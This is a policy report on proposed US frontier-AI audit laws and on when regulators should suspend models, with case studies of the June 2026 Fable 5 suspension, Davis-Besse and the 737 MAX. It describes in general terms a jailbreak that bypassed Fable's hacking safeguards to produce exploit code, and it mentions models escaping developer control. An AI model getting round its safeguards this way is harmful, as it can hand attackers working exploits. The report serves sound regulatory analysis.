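Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI audits, but several members have proposed one. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026. Under the bill, a very large developer would have two weeks to respond in writing to a finding that its safeguards are inadequate. The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the problem, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model if the danger were imminent.

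The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

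### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
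| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

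A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous.

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the penalties are much heavier. A developer that breaks its framework faces up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If a developer released a model without a promised test, and a court treated this as a violation lasting 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. In Illinois, the maximum could be as little as $1 million for a first violation.

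The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to make the developer comply. If the developer had skipped a promised test, a court might order it to withdraw the model until it ran the test. The government would have to prove only that the developer had broken its own rule, not that disaster was near.

Heavier penalties give developers more reason to promise less in their frameworks. The bill limits this by directing a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. An IVO would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough.

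### From a finding to a filing

The IVO would carry out an adequacy assessment against a benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the risks.

A useful model might meet this standard quite easily. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could well bring benefits worth more. The bill prescribes no formula, so an IVO could reject this reasoning, but the developer would have a reasonable argument against a finding of inadequacy.

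The IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks call for it. Each report starts a timetable:

- **Day 0:** The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists any failures or weaknesses and recommends corrective action.
- **By day 14:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendations.
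- **Within seven more days:** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
- **By day 30:** The developer files a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary. It also publishes the report, with redactions.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days rather than wait six months. The developer then has a week to reply, the IVO has another week to give its opinion, and both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether a developer has followed the IVO's recommendations.

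None of this would happen soon after the bill passed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and would then have to license an IVO able to take on a client. Very large developers would have another year to retain one.

### Does the developer have to fix the problem?

A very large developer faces a penalty under section 5, the part of the bill on IVOs, if it does any of the following:

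- fails to retain an IVO;
- refuses the IVO access to information it reasonably needs;
- fails to answer a report, or to file with the Under Secretary, on time;
- fails to obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary requires;
- fails to publish the report;
- misrepresents or omits something material in its filing after an assessment.

Each violation can cost a developer $1 million a day, but failing to carry out corrective action is not listed as a violation. A developer could therefore owe $100 million for answering a report 100 days late, but might owe nothing if it answered on time and said it would make no changes.

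A government lawyer could dispute this reading by pointing to two phrases in section 5. The developer must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take "to implement the corrective actions", which implies that it will take some. The section also applies "corrective action obligations" to models that a developer uses internally, which implies that such obligations exist. But no provision in section 5 requires the developer to carry out a recommendation, and courts usually want clear words before they impose a penalty.

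Another part of the bill supports the narrower reading. An IVO can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe, but not if it recommended adequate corrective action and the developer failed to take it. The drafters therefore foresaw that a developer might ignore that advice, and they still did not include doing so in the list of conduct that can be penalised.

A developer that promised a change and then did not make it would be in more trouble. If it never meant to make the change, its filing contained a misrepresentation. If it changed its mind later, the IVO might have to issue a new report that the filing was no longer accurate. That would start another round of replies but would not in itself bring a penalty.

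Regulations could perhaps close the gap, since section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might allow a rule that developers must follow recommendations. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and the bill creates licences only for IVOs. It may therefore mean that an IVO must correct its own work or lose its licence. Even if a rule did bind developers, the penalties in section 5 are for violating listed subsections of the bill, and the list does not include the rules.

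It seems better to use the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could require every very large developer to promise, in its framework, to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer that refused would then be breaking its own framework, and the bill does penalise that.

This route also has weaknesses. The bill's list of what a framework must contain does not mention the Under Secretary's requirements, although the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) says frameworks must conform to them. The summary also calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which a developer could quote in court.

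Without such a rule, a developer could keep running a model for months after its IVO had called the safeguards inadequate. The Under Secretary could order more assessments, customers could read the published reports, and victims of a later accident could use them as evidence. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores its request for better safeguards, although the Commission must first do its own evaluation of the model.

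The size of the gap also depends on what "imminent" means, because the government gains much stronger powers when the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so any model that carries one today might qualify, even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, there would be hardly any gap. But the bill directs IVOs to refer inadequate models for an emergency order only if they pose an imminent risk, which would be a strange limit if nearly all inadequate models posed one. A court would therefore probably require the disaster to be fairly close.

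### The emergency order

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to act. The Secretary can also act without a referral, including against a smaller frontier developer that has no IVO.

An emergency order can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary could, for instance, limit the model to certain customers or allow its use only with a particular safeguard. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered copy.

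The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so it is a true stop order, unlike the EU's "request" to withdraw a model.

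The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The hearing gives the developer limited protection, because the Secretary also picks the hearing officer and makes the final determination.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, or until seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Suppose the Secretary serves one on 1 March and the developer applies for a hearing on 5 March. The Secretary must decide by 4 April. If the decision comes that day, the order expires on 11 April, so the Secretary has a week to replace it with a final order. If the Secretary doesn't, the developer can put the model back into use. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially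 different.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if corrective action could remove the danger, describe that action. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions, and must answer an application to lift it within 14 days.

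No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for 45 days on the Secretary's preliminary view alone. If no final order followed, the developer might never get to ask a court whether the provisional order was justified.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, judges usually defer to the agency on technical questions.

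Violating an emergency order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the rules on IVOs. Wilful violation is also a crime. The Attorney General can obtain a court order to enforce the suspension without the proof of irreparable harm that courts ordinarily require.

The procedure does more to protect developers from a hasty order than to protect the public from official inaction. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but need not explain a decision to ignore an IVO's referral. State attorneys general who opt in could not issue an emergency order themselves, but they would receive such referrals, so an ignored warning might still become known.

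### What happens to other federal powers and state laws?

Section 8, which creates the emergency order, would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to suspend or restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action officials took on that ground.

The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 suggest how this might work. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

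If section 8 had been law, Anthropic could have argued that the department was really acting against an imminent catastrophic risk and had to follow the emergency procedure. The department could have answered that it was acting on a different ground, keeping a hacking tool from foreigners. The clause would therefore not rule out export controls. It might even encourage officials to describe a danger as less than imminent to avoid the hearing and the time limits.

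Under Section 9, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning external audits, incident reports or openness about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban would also cover the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. A state could argue that duties in an existing law are not "new", but the word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary suggest otherwise.

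States would keep their general laws, such as those on negligence, and could still protect children and regulate their own use of AI. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for violating the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

Section 9 has no start date, so its override would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. During that year, there might be no US law requiring a developer to do either. The override also has no end date, whereas the June draft would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

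For a very large developer, the FRONTIER Act would still be stricter than the Illinois law in most ways, because it adds an adequacy assessment, daily penalties and the emergency order. But its rules on false statements are narrower. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, while the federal bill penalises a developer's false statements only in its transparency reports, its registration with Commerce and, for a very large developer, its filing after an IVO's assessment.

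### Who supports the FRONTIER Act?

The sponsors say the bill would protect the public while giving companies one set of rules. Obernolte said it would provide "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Other supporters of the FRONTIER Act mainly like its flexibility. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far because it licenses expert assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likewise argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that verifiers should compete to improve their methods. These are good reasons to let an IVO decide what a developer should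 change, but they do not explain why the developer should be free to refuse.

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company supports parts of the bill, including compulsory independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The company also has a commercial reason to want a federal law, since the bill would displace the evaluations every four months that it opposes in Massachusetts.

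Safety advocates have found the proposal harder to judge. One safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By October, many advocates were describing the FRONTIER Act as the stronger option because they had seen a draft bill from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic had published its own proposal for federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. It calls for the government to have the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". It also calls for civil penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

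Anthropic's framework goes further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. The government could act on a significant risk even if it was not imminent, including a finding that falls into the bill's gap. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as this framework.

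On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

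Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. But the Secretary could not then issue an order, so the department would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) sets out critics' objections that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for them later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects the evaluators to compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

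The critics also think that the court procedure would make dangerous models very hard to stop. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin believes it could leave the public with less protection than existing law.

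Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the draft's provisions on state law to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down a model. He added that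 the damage threshold came from California law and that Anthropic was open to reconsidering it.

Cimino argued that the power to block models is substantial and that officials could abuse it, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and compared the procedure to urgent action against workplace or chemical hazards. He also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model.

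Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, rejects the comparison with workplace hazards because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He notes that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without warning the company first. He wants the government to take a dangerous model offline and argue about it afterwards.

Anthropic's worry about abuse is reasonable, because it had lost the use of two models for part of June. But the FRONTIER Act also protects developers, through time limits, a hearing and court review after the order. The two texts differ mainly in who could be harmed before the facts are settled. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose up to 45 days of business to an order that turned out to be wrong, while under Anthropic's draft, the public would stay exposed to a dangerous model until the court decided. For a risk that could kill many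 people, the FRONTIER Act's choice seems better, as long as the Secretary can't keep the order in force without new evidence.

The same disagreement may have delayed a bill in the Senate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by the congressional news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill when differences with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly wanted mandatory risk disclosure and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions.

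### Kill switches, federal testing and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill on 23 July that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. A company without a working switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

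Lieu's bill deals with emergencies rather than audits, but an auditor could check beforehand whether the switch works. Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill. It could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would recognise another federal power to stop a model over imminent catastrophic risk only if the law creating that power expressly referred to section 8. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to add that reference.

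Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the government do the testing, through an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not release an advanced model without taking part and giving the department the information it asked for. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark and leaves the consequences of a bad result to later legislation.

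Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks in October. On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A right to sue could give audit findings more force, because a victim could use an auditor's warning that the developer ignored as evidence of negligence.

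The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). If an evaluator found one of those traits, that would be evidence that the model was illegal, so the regulator would not need to weigh the model's benefits against its risks.

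None of these proposals had become law by early December. A narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI systems would be a priority for Casar in the next Congress.

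## When should a finding stop a model from being used?

A finding should stop a model from being used when leaving it in use is expected to do more harm than interrupting it. If the possible disaster is large enough, this can apply even to a model that is probably safe. Regulators find this rule hard to follow. US officials let a damaged nuclear plant run for weeks past an inspection deadline, and let an airliner keep flying after its first fatal crash. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government forced two AI models offline within a day, based on evidence it did not publish.

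### What a stop order can reach

A regulator could forbid a developer from releasing a model, cut off customers who already use it, restrict how the developer's own staff use it, or halt its training.

A developer can easily cut off customers when the model runs on its own servers. Customers never hold a copy, so the developer can disconnect them all in hours. This does not work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published. An order could require the developer to take down the download page and large cloud companies to stop offering the model, but copies would remain on private machines.

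An order to stop the use of an open-weight model is sure to work only if it comes before the weights are published. The regulator has to decide earlier and with less evidence, because it cannot allow publication, see how people use the model, and then reverse its decision. In the US, such an order might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections.

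A rule that covers only release would miss danger inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's own testing. Thieves can also steal a model that the developer never meant to release.

Accounts of Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill differ on when officials could act. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) says they could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause" such harm. Under the first description, officials could not act on an auditor's warning until the harm had begun.

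Halting training takes nothing away from existing customers, though it leaves expensive computers idle. Halting makes the most sense when the developer cannot contain the model during tests, or when the model is gaining a dangerous ability as it trains.

### The cost of each error

A regulator can err by stopping a safe model or by leaving a dangerous one running. The figures below are invented to show how the two errors compare.

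Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster over the next 45 days, which is an expected loss of $20 billion. Suspending a safe model for that time would cost its developer and users $2 billion. The regulator could instead block only the uses that look risky, such as anything related to hacking. That would cost $0.2 billion if the model was safe, and would leave a fifth of the expected loss if it was dangerous. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in billions of dollars, counting disruption as a cost only when the model is safe.

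| Chance that the model is dangerous | Leave it running | Block risky uses | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.98 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 2.10 | 1.00 |

If the regulator can only suspend the model or leave it in use, it should suspend once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 9%. A judge applying the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", would wait until the chance exceeded 50%. At 20%, leaving the model in use would cost $4 billion on average, compared with $1.6 billion for suspending it, even though the model would probably be safe.

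The threshold depends heavily on the chance that a dangerous model would cause the disaster, which nobody knows well. If that chance were 0.5% instead of 5%, the regulator should suspend a model only when it is more than 50% likely to be dangerous, and the civil standard would be about right. An auditor may therefore help most by estimating how likely the harm is and how soon it could come, rather than by declaring the model "safe" or "unsafe".

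The calculation also leaves out some of the harm done by stopping a safe model. Security staff use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so a suspension can leave that software less secure. Repeated mistaken suspensions could also discourage investment or push customers towards foreign models that the regulator cannot inspect.

### How the US government took two models offline

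Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

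The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disconnected all users.

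#### The stated ground

The letter cited national security without describing a specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave the government's reasons to the press and on social media. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

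The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the restriction covered foreign nationals of every country. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the weights or the code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that this authority extended to remote use.

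#### The evidence

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed an Amazon report that it believed was the basis for the order. In that report, Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

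Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the test. The result is good evidence that what Amazon extracted was not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence that the same technique could not have extracted something worse. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any hole in Fable's safeguards deserved attention. That was a good reason to test the jailbreak further, but 90 minutes was too short to do so properly.

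#### The review

Anthropic had no hearing before an independent official. A court challenge would also have been difficult, because federal law exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agency actions in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers, but those cases are harder to win.

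One customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress had already asked Commerce what authority it relied on and how it had evaluated the models.

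#### The way back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how, on 26 June, Commerce let a list of named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos again. Until then, the order had covered some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem, a flaw Rozenshtein had pointed out. Any stop order should exempt staff who are repairing the model.

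Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to expand government evaluators' early access to its most advanced models. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a recall.

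### Davis-Besse: waiting for proof

In August 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of certain reactors to check for a newly discovered kind of cracking in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to finish by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency never issued it, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

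Workers examining the lid that March found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, found that the agency had come to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before closing a plant, although it could close one if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The report also found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the agency's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running.

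The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, added a more practical explanation in *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues Related to the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant's Shutdown* (2004). The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. They underestimated the risk, but even their estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

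The NRC already had the legal power to close Davis-Besse, but it lacked a written rule on how much evidence was enough to do so. Its staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the hole, which they could have discovered only by insisting on the inspection. This suggests that an AI regulator should be able to stop a model from being used because the developer has not done an essential test, without having to prove what the test would find.

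### The 737 MAX: waiting for better data

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. That December, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA had warned pilots about the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software responsible.

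On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU did so on 12 March, when the FAA still said its review gave no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, and did not let it fly again for 20 months.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *FAA Has Completed 737 MAX Return to Service Efforts* (2023) that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the plane soon after the second crash. One had roughly estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Senior officials preferred to wait for more detailed data.

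The FAA's decision in December 2018 to wait for new software was more troubling. It accepted a real chance of a crash during the wait, and one happened. A few months may have looked tolerable because fifteen crashes spread over decades average one every few years. An AI regulator would face the same choice if a developer promised better safeguards in the next version and asked to keep the current one running. The regulator should at least estimate the risk during the wait and consider limits on the model until the new safeguards are ready.

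Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX are famous because the delays turned out badly. Regulators also delay when nothing goes wrong, and investigators rarely write reports about those cases. The two cases are therefore good evidence that officials can be too reluctant to use a drastic power, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Designing the power

Either a regulator or a court could decide whether to stop a model from being used. A regulator has technical staff and can act within hours. A judge is more independent but usually needs the facts explained, and the model may stay in use in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, while Anthropic's leaked draft would give it to a court. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator issue a short order and require it to ask a court for anything longer, so that the regulator can act quickly but a judge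 makes the final decision.

The regulator should need less evidence for a brief order to stop using a model than for a long one, because a brief order gives everyone time to run more tests and does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. If a developer has refused an inspection, it seems fair to make the developer prove that the model is safe.

Holding a hearing before stopping a model's use can save everyone trouble, since the developer may be able to explain the finding or fix the fault. If the danger is too urgent for that, the hearing should follow within days. In June, a hearing would have let Anthropic show an independent official that weaker models could do the same thing.

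**Automatic expiry.** An order without an end date lasts until officials choose to lift it, and they have little reason to hurry. If the order expires automatically, they have to justify keeping it. But a busy agency may let an order lapse while the model is still unsafe, so the regulator needs to be able to renew it based on new evidence.

**Full suspension or limits.** In the invented example, blocking risky uses had the lowest expected loss across a wide range of probabilities. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act also allows such limits, but they work only if the developer can enforce them. A regulator worried about a model that escapes its test environment would gain little by blocking customers' questions about hacking. For a narrow jailbreak like the one in June, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to a weaker model until the new filter was ready. Anthropic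 now does something similar by having an older model answer requests to Fable that the filter blocks.

### Political abuse or a power nobody can use?

The June order came during a political fight. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for those actions "slim". Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

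This doesn't prove that the export controls were retaliation. Amazon's warning was real, and other companies had called officials too. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to rival models with similar hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

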